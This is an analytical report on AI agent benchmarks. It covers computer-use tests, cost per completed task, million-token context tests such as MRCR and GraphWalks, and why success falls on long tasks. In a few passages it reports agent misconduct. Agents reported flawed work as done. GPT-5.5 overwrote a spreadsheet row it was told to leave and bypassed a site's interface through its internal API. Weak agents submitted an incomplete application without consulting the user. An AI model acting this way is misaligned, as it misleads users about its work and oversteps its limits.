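The agent sees only screenshots. It gets no text from inside the document, no direct access to the file and no accessibility tree, the structured description of a page that browsers provide for screen readers. It couldn't read a spreadsheet from the page's source code either, because Office for the web draws much of its interface as a picture. The agent has 15 browser tools for actions such as clicking coordinates, sending keystrokes and scrolling, and a "batch" tool that runs several actions in one call. Most tasks allow two hours and 120 turns, with 50 more turns if the agent has to deliver a second file.

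GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% at maximum effort, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. The grader awards partial credit for each item. Two tasks that involve following a drawn line account for most of the points the top models lost. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100%, Astra 99.9%, Terra 99.6% and Sol 99.5%, so the ranking of the top four depends on the two line-following tasks. Artificial Analysis tried to make the test harder, for example by revising tasks until some model failed and by removing shortcuts, but none of these changes produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use.

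Cost did separate them. An attempt cost $0.17 with Terra and $2.90 with Opus 5.5, a ratio of 17. Opus costs four times as much per token, so it must also have used roughly four times as many tokens. Terra needed 1.9 minutes of generation per task and Opus 7.8. (Artificial Analysis calculated these times from the number of output tokens and each model's speed, so they leave out waiting for Excel to load.)

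Both models were cheaper to run without the browser. In a second set of runs, Artificial Analysis gave the models the same briefs and files, but replaced the browser with three tools for running code, viewing an image and finishing the task. The top models scored two to three points higher, and the cost of an attempt fell to $0.087 for Terra and $0.94 for Opus. The saving was larger on a separate set of 25 banking tasks, where using code instead of the browser cut Terra's cost by about 80%. These tasks have a median of ten source files each and allow 350 to 900 turns, so the saving was probably larger because screenshots accumulate over long browser sessions.

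Terra and Opus lost points mainly by misreading the screen, and lost none to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Agents that misread the screen usually reported the flawed work as done.

### Is computer use solved?

Five months earlier, the startup Steelman Labs had argued the opposite in *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), citing the 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and a best result of 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam. It called agents unreliable, slow and expensive, and considered ever larger models and more tokens a dead end. Steelman Labs has an interest in this conclusion because it is developing an alternative in which a separate model handles the motor control, but the figures were right when it published them.

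Differences in scoring, models and tasks roughly account for the 77-point gap between the 20.6% and 98% scores, so both can be right. The 20.6% that Steelman Labs quoted is a binary score. The same run had a partial score of 54.8%, so the scoring rule explains 34 points. Newer models had raised the best partial score to 77.9% by September, which explains another 23. The last 20 points come from the difference in tasks and any gains the models made between September and December. OSWorld 2.0's tasks are much longer, with a limit of 500 steps compared with 120 turns for most of the office tasks, and agents complete fewer tasks as the work gets longer. Taking these factors in another order would change their sizes, but none of them is small.

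The titles also differ in how broad their claims are. Steelman Labs asked whether an agent could file taxes on a government portal, fix a text document or test a website. The office test is relevant to the task of fixing a document.

Steelman Labs thinks agents fail because they can't handle graphical interfaces properly and therefore avoid them. On one OSWorld 2.0 task, for instance, GPT-5.5 booked a hotel suite by finding the website's internal API and sending the reservation to it. The action counts in the *OSWorld 2.0* paper support the claim about avoidance. GPT-5.5 used code, APIs and files for 78% of its actions, while Opus 4.7 used them for 37% and the graphical interface for another 37%.

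An agent that avoids an interface may still be able to use it. The agents in the office test had to use the interface, and the best of them made no serious errors with the mouse or keyboard. By December, at least, they could operate ordinary office software when they had to. They may avoid it simply because code is cheaper. Steelman Labs, however, believes that direct clicking would cost less than reverse-engineering a website. Artificial Analysis found that code costs a third to a half as much, but it gave the model the files, so nothing needed reverse-engineering. It is still unclear which route is cheaper on a website with an undocumented API.

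The argument is stronger for interfaces that move. Steelman Labs cites WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that require an ordinary user's reactions and motor control. People succeed more than 95% of the time, and models do far worse. The office test doesn't measure these skills, because an Excel sheet stays still while the agent decides what to do. An agent that works from separate screenshots also misses whatever happens between them.

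Aggarwal and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem when they sped up the harness. A typical harness takes two to three seconds to perform an action and return a screenshot, and they cut this to under 0.03 seconds. In one case, GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" window and received a screenshot taken before the window had appeared. It did nothing for 5.8 seconds, then requested another screenshot. These extra waits and screenshots can cancel out the time saved, and some tasks took longer overall.

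### Does the middle tier match the flagships?

Terra tied with two flagship-class models on the office test, but the tie is weak evidence of equal ability because all the models scored 98%. Comparing the same models on an easy test and a hard one is more informative. Aggarwal and colleagues did this with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, using the same infrastructure for both tests and counting partial credit. On 50 tasks from the first OSWorld, Flash at low effort scored 91.6%, equal to Astra's best, and cost $0.11 per task compared with Astra's $0.71. On the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, Flash reached only about 60% at medium or high effort while Astra reached 77%, which shows that the tie on the first test was due to saturation.

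The tiers show the same tendency:

| Test and date | Type of score | Mid-tier model | More expensive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified, June 2026 | Tasks passed | Sonnet 5, 81.2% | Opus 4.8, 83.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 | Binary | Sonnet 4.6, 8.3% | Opus 4.8, 18.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 | Partial | Sonnet 4.6, 41.5% | Opus 4.8, 49.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, September 2026 | Partial | GPT-5.6 Terra, 50.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 62.7% |
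| Office test, December 2026 | Partial | GPT-6.1 Terra, 98% | GPT-6 Astra, 98% |

Terminal-Bench, in which agents do programming work by typing commands, is an extreme example of how much scores can depend on the version of a benchmark. On version 2.1, Anthropic measured 80.4% for Sonnet 5, close to the 83.4% reported for GPT-5.5. On version 4.0, Sonnet 5 scored 10.3%, which shows far more room for improvement than the older version did.

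Sonnet 5.5's 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a large and real improvement, but it doesn't establish parity with Opus 5.5. In the launch summary, Anthropic compares the two Sonnets on this test and includes Opus only in the GDPval-AA comparison. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 among the tests on which Opus 5.5 achieved some of Anthropic's highest scores yet. Anthropic recommends Opus for complex work that requires careful judgment, and Sonnet for well-scoped everyday tasks.

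The best evidence that a mid-tier model can match a more expensive one is Terra's result on Agents' Last Exam. One task is to build a 3D model from an architect's drawings, and another is to log every shot in an animated film, with time codes, for the people restoring it. OpenAI reports that Terra at medium effort scored 15 percentage points above GPT-5.6 Terra at about a third of the cost, and performed on par with GPT-6 Astra, whose tokens cost ten times as much. The best score on this test in July was 26.2%, which left plenty of room for a better model to score higher, so a tie here is much stronger evidence of parity than a tie at 98%.

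However, Terra's tie is with an older flagship, so it doesn't show that Terra equals the best model on sale today. Astra was already on Yutori's list at the beginning of September, Terra came out at the end of October, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Cheaper models have been catching up with older, more expensive ones for years. In 2024, Anthropic said that its small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, matched its previous largest, Claude 3 Opus, on many evaluations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) similarly places that model at the level of the more expensive Fable 5.1 on most work. Buyers still benefit from this kind of parity, because if Terra can do what Astra did in September, it can do it at a tenth of the price per token.

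Agents' Last Exam also covers much more than operating a screen. Agents can use shell commands, code and APIs, and according to the *OSWorld 2.0* paper, only 34% of the benchmark's public tasks name graphical software as the main tool. So Terra's result is better evidence about professional work in general than about using graphical software.

### Cost per completed task

A mid-tier model costs less per token but may need more tokens. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Sonnet 5, at its planned price of $3 and $15 per million tokens, cost $2.29 per task on the Intelligence Index, about 15% more than Opus 4.8. At the $2 and $10 that Anthropic eventually kept, the same work would cost about $1.53, roughly a quarter less than Opus.

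Failed attempts also cost money, so the cost of one completed task is the average cost of an attempt divided by the completion rate. On OSWorld 2.0, that is about $269 for Sonnet 4.6 ($22.3 / 0.083) and about $411 for Opus 4.8 with single actions ($76.1 / 0.185). Sonnet costs 29% as much as Opus per attempt, but 65% as much per completed task.

| Model and action setting | Cost per attempt | Binary completion | Cost per completed task |
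|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, single | $22.3 | 8.3% | $269 |
| Opus 4.7, single | $35.8 | 13.9% | $258 |
| Opus 4.7, batched | $33.6 | 18.2% | $185 |
| Opus 4.8, single | $76.1 | 18.5% | $411 |
| Opus 4.8, batched | $72.4 | 20.6% | $351 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | $25.5 | 13.0% | $196 |

*OSWorld 2.0, June 2026, 500 steps, highest effort. The last column divides the first by the second.*

Opus 4.7 completed more tasks than Sonnet, the mid-tier model, and cost slightly less per completed task, even with single actions. Stopping Sonnet early would have saved more money than switching to Opus. Snorkel AI estimates that the whole run, with a limit of 150 steps, costs $800 for Sonnet at maximum effort and $410 at medium effort. Sonnet completed five tasks (4.6%) at each effort level, so the cost per completed task was $160 at maximum effort and $82 at medium. If these estimates are comparable with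 those in the paper, raising the limit to 500 steps added four completed tasks for about $1,600 more.

This calculation leaves out a lot, including the effect of luck, which matters with only nine completions. The same agent might have finished five tasks or sixteen, which would put the cost at about $480 or $150 per completed task. The comparable range for Opus 4.8 is about $280 to $630. Because the ranges overlap, another run could reverse the order.

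The calculation also gives no credit for unfinished tasks. If a person can pick up where the agent stopped, it makes more sense to divide the cost by the partial score. That gives $54 for Sonnet and $154 for Opus 4.8, a much bigger advantage for the cheaper model. However, the $269 figure is an average over the tasks Sonnet finished, and Sonnet might fail some of the others no matter how many attempts one paid for.

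The largest omission is probably the time people spend checking. At these completion rates, Sonnet makes about twelve attempts for every success and Opus 4.8 between five and six, and someone has to check which one worked. If each check takes 15 minutes, checking adds three hours of human work per completed task for Sonnet and about an hour and 20 minutes for Opus. A skilled person could do the median OSWorld 2.0 task from scratch in about 1.6 hours.

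## What do million-token context tests measure, and how do models score?

The agent that filed the expense claim in OSWorld 2.0 read the account codes at step 9 and didn't start the claim form until step 290. If each screenshot takes 1,500 tokens, there were about 420,000 tokens between the two steps. A million-token window can hold them, but the model still has to find the codes again and not confuse them with similar numbers it has seen since.

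Long-context tests measure three abilities separately from clicking and typing: finding one fact in a long text, telling many similar passages apart, and reasoning over material spread through the whole input. The best models had more or less mastered finding a single fact by 2024. On the best-known test of telling passages apart, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in September 2026 on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. GPT-5.4 had scored 36.6% on inputs of that length in the spring. Results on reasoning over the whole input are lower and patchier. Neither Sonnet 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Terra seems to have a published score near a million tokens on any of these tests.

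### One fact in a pile of essays

In November 2023, the developer Greg Kamradt published a test known as needle in a haystack. He inserted a sentence into essays by the investor Paul Graham saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, then asked GPT-4 Turbo what the best thing to do in San Francisco was. He repeated this with the sentence at different depths and with different lengths of text, up to 128,000 tokens. The model did well up to about 73,000 tokens. Beyond that, it began to miss the sentence, mostly when it was in the first half of the text but not right at the start.

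Such grids became common in launch announcements, but within months scores were too close to perfect for the grids to show much. Google's early 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro gives recall above 99% at a million tokens. Models had improved, but the test was also easy because the needle is unrelated to the essays around it and shares most of its words with the question, so a model can find it by matching words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes that overlap. In one example, the needle places a character's home next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to connect the opera house with the city. GPT-4o, one of the better models tested, fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

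An out-of-place needle can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to memory. Claude 2.1 scored 27% on Anthropic's version of the test, but 98% when Anthropic began the model's reply with a few words introducing the most relevant sentence. Evidently, the model could find the needle but often didn't use it to answer because it was out of place. A few months later, Claude 3 Opus commented that a needle about pizza toppings might be there to test its attention.

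Adding more needles makes the test harder even when they are all different. In a table of million-token results published by CodingFleet, a software vendor, in mid-2026, scores with one needle ranged from 78% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 99% for Gemini 3 Deep Think. With eight needles, they ranged from 41% to 89%. A vendor's blog is weak evidence for the exact figures, but the drop is what one would expect.

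### Eight poems about tapirs

*Michelangelo*, a 2024 paper by Kiran Vodrahalli and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced harder tests in which the model has to discard irrelevant text to find a hidden structure and answer a question about it. In one of the three tests, multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), the model reads a long conversation in which a user has requested many pieces of writing, some of them easy to confuse, and then has to reproduce one of them. Performance often dropped sharply before 32,000 tokens, even in models that scored almost perfectly on needle-in-a-haystack tests.

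OpenAI released its own, harder version in April 2025, and most scores labeled MRCR now come from this one. Version 2 corrected the answer key for about 5% of the questions. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, an entry in an online directory of benchmarks, gives the typical request as "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". A question works like this:

1. OpenAI had GPT-4o write a stock of short pieces in ten formats, such as poems and blog posts, on several hundred subjects.
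2. A program strings these pieces together into one long conversation, with a user's request before each. In the eight-needle version, eight of the requests are identical, say for a poem about tapirs, and each has a different poem as its reply. The rest of the conversation might include a poem about rocks or a blog post about tapirs.
3. The last message requests one of the eight by number, with a given string of random letters and digits in front and no other text.
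4. The grading program looks for the random string. If it is missing, the score is zero. Otherwise the program removes the string and compares the remaining text with the original poem.

The needles don't stand out from the surrounding text because a single model wrote all of it. The model under test also has to count the poems, since nothing in the second poem identifies it as the second.

The comparison uses a standard text-matching function from the programming language Python. It counts the characters in matching stretches of the two texts (M), doubles that number and divides it by the combined length of both texts (T):

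similarity = 2M / T

Suppose the right answer is "tapir at dawn" and the model writes "tapir at dusk". Each has 13 characters including spaces, and the first ten match, so 20 of the 26 characters match and the similarity is 0.77. A perfect copy scores 1. The benchmark score is the average over all questions, sometimes called the mean match ratio.

Wrong answers usually earn some credit on the test, because two poems about tapirs will share some wording. A model could score 76% by returning the right poem in 70 cases out of 100 and wrong ones with an average similarity of 0.2 in the other 30, so the score isn't the percentage of cases in which it returned the right poem. Aigazine, a news site, incorrectly says the test accepts only the exact answer.

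A model that picked one of the eight poems at random and copied it perfectly would be right one time in eight, for an average score of at least 12.5%. Anthropic reported 18.5% at a million tokens for Sonnet 4.5, the mid-tier Claude of late 2025. If the wrong poems had an average similarity of 0.07 to the right one, guessing would produce about the same score. At that length, Sonnet 4.5 may have been able to find poems about tapirs with little ability to tell which was which.

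### Walking through a graph

OpenAI released a second test, GraphWalks, on the same day as its version of MRCR. A person could answer an MRCR question by reading the text once and counting the tapir poems. OpenAI designed GraphWalks to require more than reading the text once in order.

GraphWalks gives the model a graph, written as a long list of one-way connections (edges) between points (nodes) with meaningless names. At a million tokens, the list has tens of thousands of edges in no useful order. The model does one of two tasks. In a breadth-first search (BFS), it lists all nodes a given number of steps from a starting node. In the "parents" task, it lists the nodes with an edge leading to a given node.

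A small example has six edges: A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, C→E and E→F. The task is to find the nodes exactly two steps from A. One step leads to B and C. B leads to D, and C leads to D and E, so the answer is D and E. F is three steps away. In the full-sized version, C→E might appear near the top of the list and A→C near the bottom, so the model would read C→E before reaching the edge that makes it relevant.

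Because the answer is a set, the grader uses two fractions. Precision is the share of the listed nodes that are right, and recall is the share of the right nodes that the model listed. The score, called F1, combines them so that a model needs both:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D, F | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
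| D | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| B, C, D, E | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 |

The last row shows what a model would answer if it read "two steps away" as "up to two steps away". OpenAI's instructions exclude that reading, but a developer that rewords them can change the score without changing the model. The scoring formula also fails when the correct answer is an empty set, as it can be for a parents question, because it then divides zero by zero. The grader needs a special rule for these cases, and two testers with different rules will get different averages from identical answers.

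Comparing the two operations gives some idea of how much the extra steps lower scores. For a parents question, the model looks for edges that end in one known name. For a BFS question, it has to search again for every node it finds. In CodingFleet's table, Opus 4.6 scored 72% on parents at a million tokens and about 40% on BFS, while GPT-5.5 scored 58.5% and 45.4%. Both operations use the same type of input, so the difficulty of finding things in a long text can't explain the whole gap. Opus 4.6 did better on parents and GPT-5.5 did better on BFS, which suggests that retrieval and multi-step reasoning improve somewhat independently.

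### Novels, and answers spread over many pages

Both tests are synthetic, meaning a program generates the questions and answers. This makes them cheap to produce, easy to lengthen and hard to answer from memory. It also means the text has no plot, argument or chronology, and hardly any sentence changes the meaning of another.

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tests models on real, recently published novels. People hired for the study, who had already read the novels, wrote pairs of statements about them, one true and one false, that differ in a detail of the story. A model gets the whole book and judges each statement separately. It earns credit only if it gets both right, so guessing scores 25%. People who have read the book find this easy. GPT-4o scored highest of the models, at 55.8%, and none of the openly available models beat guessing, although several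 had done well on synthetic tests. Models did much better when a single sentence settled the question than when it depended on the book as a whole. Even when they judged a statement correctly, their explanations were often wrong.

These are 2024 results on books far shorter than a million tokens, and today's models would surely do better. The mismatch with synthetic scores is less dated. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examined it systematically across 59 models and several kinds of long-document work, such as summarizing and answering with citations. Needle scores did not reliably predict performance on the other work, and scores on the different kinds of work correlated only weakly with each other.

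Real documents may be harder to search than random ones. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) hid needles in essays, then shuffled the essays' sentences. The 18 models they tested did better on the shuffled version, though one would expect coherent text to be easier. Nobody seems to know quite why, but the result is a reason to be careful about extrapolating from a string of unrelated poems to a contract or a court file.

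*MLRBench* (Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) is a synthetic reasoning test whose questions are closer to ordinary ones than those in GraphWalks. It covers seven languages and includes questions that require several linked facts, questions that require a count or a list, and questions that the text doesn't answer. A hypothetical example is a long story that mentions on scattered pages who picked up, dropped or handed over which objects, with a question about how many objects Mary has at the end, a number that no sentence states. The open model tested had most trouble with counting, identifying missing information, and languages that have less training text. The researchers estimated that it made effective use of less than 30% of its advertised context. This result is for one small model in 2025, and the experiment would be worth repeating on a current one.

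*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models on this sort of question. Part of the benchmark uses transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, with questions about totals and patterns over whole sessions. The model has to examine every passage and then add up the results. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the mid-tier Claude Sonnet 4 all scored below 50%, although models of this class already passed needle tests easily at that length.

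### Scores near a million tokens

MRCR v2 with eight needles has the longest run of published results:

| Model | Score | Length of input | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5% | 1M | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | 512K–1M | March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 1M | March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | 1M | Mid-2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | 1M | Mid-2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | 512K–1M | September 2026 |
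| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 512K–1M | September 2026 |

*The March figures come from the survey Long Context Benchmarks, the mid-2026 ones from CodingFleet and the September ones from OpenAI.*

The older rows are out of date, but they show that a large context window did not guarantee a high score. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models that all advertised a million tokens, and the best scored three times as high as the worst. It also warns about score curves that stop early. GPT-5.2 looked almost perfect on this test, with 98.2% between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, but its results ended at 256,000. The decline beyond that point became visible only with GPT-5.4, which had a larger window.

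By September, OpenAI's best model, Astra, lost few points on MRCR even in very long contexts. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, against 91.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 96.3% against 73.8% in the next range up. OpenAI ran these tests itself and reported each model's best score at any effort setting, so users at the default setting might see lower scores. Its table has no scores for Claude or Gemini models. Willison commented that OpenAI may have solved one of the field's ongoing challenges, which looks about right for telling similar passages apart. But MRCR doesn't require the model to combine the passages, so these scores don't show how well Astra would do on GraphWalks or with a novel.

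Progress has also been uneven. Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as its direct predecessor, Opus 4.6. According to allthings.how, Anthropic's own system card documents this regression alongside gains in programming. CodingFleet interprets it as a tradeoff in calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) rather than a loss of ability. That is possible, because a model that declines to identify the fifth poem gets zero, while one that guesses gets partial credit for a wrong poem and sometimes picks the right one. But a few refusals can't easily explain a drop of 44 points, and in either case the user doesn't get the right poem.

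The table includes no current mid-tier models. Anthropic's overview of Sonnet 5.5 lists no long-context scores, and neither does TrustList's entry for Terra. Gemini 4 Neon has no well-documented score near a million tokens either. The cost of testing can't explain these missing scores. OpenAI's public dataset has 100 eight-needle questions between 512,000 and a million tokens long. At an average of 750,000 tokens each, they would use 75 million input tokens, which would cost about $150 on either Sonnet 5.5 or Terra.

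Older results suggest caution in inferring the missing scores from the flagships' scores. When OpenAI launched the GPT-4.1 family in April 2025, it published scores for all three sizes on the easier two-needle version. At 128,000 tokens, the full model scored 57.2%, the "mini" 47.2% and the "nano" 36.6%. At a million, they scored 46.3%, 33.3% and 12.0%. The smallest model had about two thirds of the largest one's score at the shorter length and about a quarter at the longer one. If the same holds today, a mid-tier model could match a flagship on short inputs and fall well behind on long ones. It may not hold, since GPT-6.1 Terra is newer than Astra and OpenAI may have trained it differently. OpenAI charges extra for long prompts to Terra, but there is no public measurement of how well the model uses the extra text.

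How much of a model's advertised context is usable depends on how many errors the user can tolerate. *RULER* (2024), a set of synthetic tests by Hsieh, Sun and colleagues at Nvidia, counted a length as effective if a model scored at least 85.6%, an older reference model's score on short texts. Only about half of the models that claimed 32,000 tokens or more passed at 32,000. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's MRCR results give a usable window of about 512,000 tokens, roughly half of what OpenAI advertises, for a user who requires 85%, and the full million for a user who accepts 70%. Astra passes at both levels. These windows apply only to MRCR; the usable window will be shorter on a harder task such as BFS and may be the full million for finding a single distinctive fact.

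### MRCR or GraphWalks?

Developers don't consistently report the same tests. Anthropic included both in a February 2026 system card, but in June the capabilities chapter of its Sonnet 5 card had no long-context section. OpenAI, which created both tests, reported both for GPT-5.5 but only MRCR in its results table for Astra.

The argument for relying on GraphWalks starts with OpenAI's reason for building it, which is that reading once and counting is a narrow skill, while much long-context work requires going back and forth through the text. For example, a programmer who wants to change a function has to find everything that calls it, then everything that calls those callers, which is a walk through a graph. MRCR is difficult because its distractors are nearly identical, but few people request the fifth of eight poems on one subject. MRCR is also close to saturation, with the best model already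 scoring 100% at half a million tokens, while GraphWalks still had room for improvement at the last count. Claude Mythos Preview ranks first on LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* with 80.0%.

MRCR is also relevant to real work, where near-duplicates are common. An inbox may hold six drafts of one contract. In OSWorld 2.0's purchase-order task, a manager posts rules and later amends them, and the agent has to apply the latest ones. A model that mixes up versions will fail that task, even if it does well on GraphWalks. MRCR's conversation is also readable prose, unlike the random node names in GraphWalks. A low score is harder to interpret on GraphWalks than on MRCR, because the model may have missed an edge, or it may have found every edge and lost track of the search.

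A more cynical explanation is that developers drop a test when their model does badly on it. Opus 4.7's MRCR score fell shortly before Anthropic published a system card without the test. But Sonnet 5's card also omits GraphWalks, on which Anthropic's results had been comparatively good. Publishing both scores would resolve this suspicion and be more useful to buyers, since the two tests measure different things.

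### Why two scores for a million tokens may not compare

LLM Stats and CodingFleet rank Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in opposite orders on GraphWalks BFS, a test of reasoning over long inputs. LLM Stats puts Opus first, with 61.5% against 45.4% for GPT-5.5, while CodingFleet puts GPT-5.5 first, with the same 45.4% against about 40% for Opus. The likely explanation is a difference in input length. The LLM Stats category covers everything above 128,000 tokens, and Opus's 61.5% probably comes from shorter inputs than its 40%. GPT-5.5's score appears under both sites' length labels.

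MRCR scores are also hard to compare when they cover different length ranges. A score for "512K–1M" averages over questions of very different lengths, so it will usually be higher than a score "at 1M", which may include only the longest. Google has listed an average for lengths up to 128,000 tokens next to a result for a million tokens alone. CodingFleet describes Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop from 84.9% to 26.3% as the steepest of any model, but the higher figure appears to be such an average, which includes short and easy inputs. The decline is real, but its steepness depends partly on which inputs that average includes.

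Differences between tokenizers also affect which questions fit in a model's context window. OpenAI sorted the MRCR questions by length with one of its own tokenizers, and the top range ends at 1,048,576 tokens. If another model's tokenizer produced 1.25 times as many tokens, the ratio Willison found between two generations of Haiku, a million-token window would hold only questions of up to 800,000 OpenAI tokens. Nearly half the questions in the top range wouldn't fit, if they are spread evenly over it. Even OpenAI's own models accept at most 922,000 tokens of input through the API, which would exclude about a quarter, though OpenAI says it ran some evaluations in its research environment, where the limit may not apply. A tester can drop the questions that don't fit, shorten them or count them as failures, and each choice gives a different score.

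The number of needles matters at least as much. On LLM Stats, MiniMax M1 40K leads the two-needle test at a million tokens with 58.6%, but the directory lists only five models for that test, all of them older. Astra scored 96.3% with eight needles, a harder test.

Small differences may also be due to chance, which on a 100-question test can move a score in the seventies up or down by as much as eight or nine points. Either chance or a different effort setting could explain the gap between the March survey's 76% for Opus 4.6 and Aigazine's 78.3%. Chance alone could also explain why GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same. The jump from 73.8% to 96.3% is far too large to be due to chance.

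Access to tools affects scores the most. A model that has the tapir conversation as a file and can run code can search for the request, count to the right occurrence and print the poem that follows. A program of about ten lines can solve any GraphWalks question perfectly at any length. The score then shows only that the model can write a short program. A long-context score therefore means little unless the tester states whether the model had to read the text or could search it.

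For a user who just wants the answer, having the model search a long text may work better than having it read the whole text. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang and Khattab stored the text as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the prompt. The model wrote code to look at parts of the text and could send a part, along with a question about it, to a fresh copy of a model. This way, the cheaper GPT-5 mini gave more than twice as many correct answers on a difficult part of Oolong as GPT-5 did when it read everything. Commercial agents have begun to work similarly. For instance, OpenAI's Codex can let Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a session that no longer fit in the context window.

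## Why does success fall as tasks get longer?

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any wrong step makes the task fail. If the steps are independent, the agent's chance of finishing a task of n steps is 0.99^n. That is 74% for 30 steps, roughly the average on the original OSWorld, and 4% for 318 steps, Claude Opus 4.7's average on OSWorld 2.0.

Small changes in p therefore have a large effect on the length of task an agent can finish. An agent with p = 99% has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and one with p = 99.5% has an even chance of finishing a 138-step task. On a test of single steps, their scores would differ by only about half a percentage point. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short benchmarks can make progress seem to slow while the length of task that models can finish is still growing fast.

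The formula seems to fit the data, but this is probably a coincidence, because real agents violate both of its assumptions. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of OSWorld 2.0's tasks when taking one action at a time, which would require p = 99.4%. At that rate, an agent would finish 83% of 30-step tasks, and leading agents scored between 79% and 83% on the first OSWorld.

One wrong step doesn't have to ruin the task. An agent that types a figure in cell C8 instead of C7 can notice the mistake in the next screenshot and move the figure. If an agent with p = 99% repairs half of its errors, only one step in 200 leaves a lasting error, and its chance of getting through 318 steps rises from 4% to 20%. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the chance is 73%.

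Errors also cluster in certain tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If errors occurred at random, tasks of similar length would have similar success rates. An agent that doesn't understand a program will probably fail at the same point on every attempt, while one that does may go hundreds of steps without an error.

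### Completion by task length on OSWorld 2.0

The *OSWorld 2.0* paper groups its June 2026 results by how long a skilled person would need for each task:

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
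| 163 minutes and over | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Binary completion with a limit of 500 steps and the highest effort setting.*

Completion falls with length, but the curve differs from the p^n curve that a constant error rate would produce. Suppose a typical task takes 25 minutes in the first group and 65 in the second. If Opus has a 20% chance of completing 25 minutes of work, a constant error rate would give it a 1.5% chance of completing 65. It actually completed 19% of the tasks in the second group. For the two stronger models, the completion rate hardly changes up to about two and a quarter hours, then drops sharply. Sonnet shows no clear trend until the last group.

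These groups are small. Sonnet's 9.5% is two tasks out of 21, and zero out of 17 is consistent with a true completion rate as high as 16%. The scoring rule also explains part of the drop on the longest tasks, where partial scores stayed high. Agents still did much of the work on these tasks but always got at least one requirement wrong.

The table also shows that agents fail surprisingly often on short tasks. Yuan and colleagues compared how difficult tasks were for people and for agents. Of the tasks that take a person less than 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for the agents (an average partial score above 0.7), and 44% were hard (below 0.3). Some obstacles would cause problems even in a five-step task. On one booking site, for example, a promotional pop-up keeps moving around the page. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent clicks where the close button was in the last screenshot.

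The higher scores from September are averages over all tasks, so they can't show whether the newer models do better on the long ones.

### What goes wrong over 300 steps

Yuan and colleagues read the agents' trajectories and found that agents dropped constraints stated in the instruction, such as a file format or a naming rule, and guessed when they should have asked. In the visa task, for example, the certificate on file is $6,000 short, and weaker agents submitted the incomplete application without contacting the simulated user. Most failures had little to do with clicking or coding.

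They also missed messages that arrived while they were working. In the purchase-order task, where the manager changes the rules partway through, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a late approval for one purchase. On the ten tasks that change while the agent works, Sonnet 4.6 had a partial score of 22%, compared with 45% for Opus and 46% for GPT-5.5. It did as well as Opus on the six tasks that require asking the user. These samples are also small, but a buyer who chooses the cheaper model may lose the most performance on tasks that change partway through.

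The agents spent only 9.8% of their activity on verification, less than on making sense of the screen (15.5%) or working out how a tool behaves (13.8%). Recovering from errors and repairing them took less than 7% for every model. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair, and Sonnet spent about 3% on each. The agents had plenty of errors to repair. In 97 of Sonnet's 108 attempts, the final result was plausible or partly complete but didn't meet the exact requirements. In the simple model, more repair could have kept success from falling so fast.

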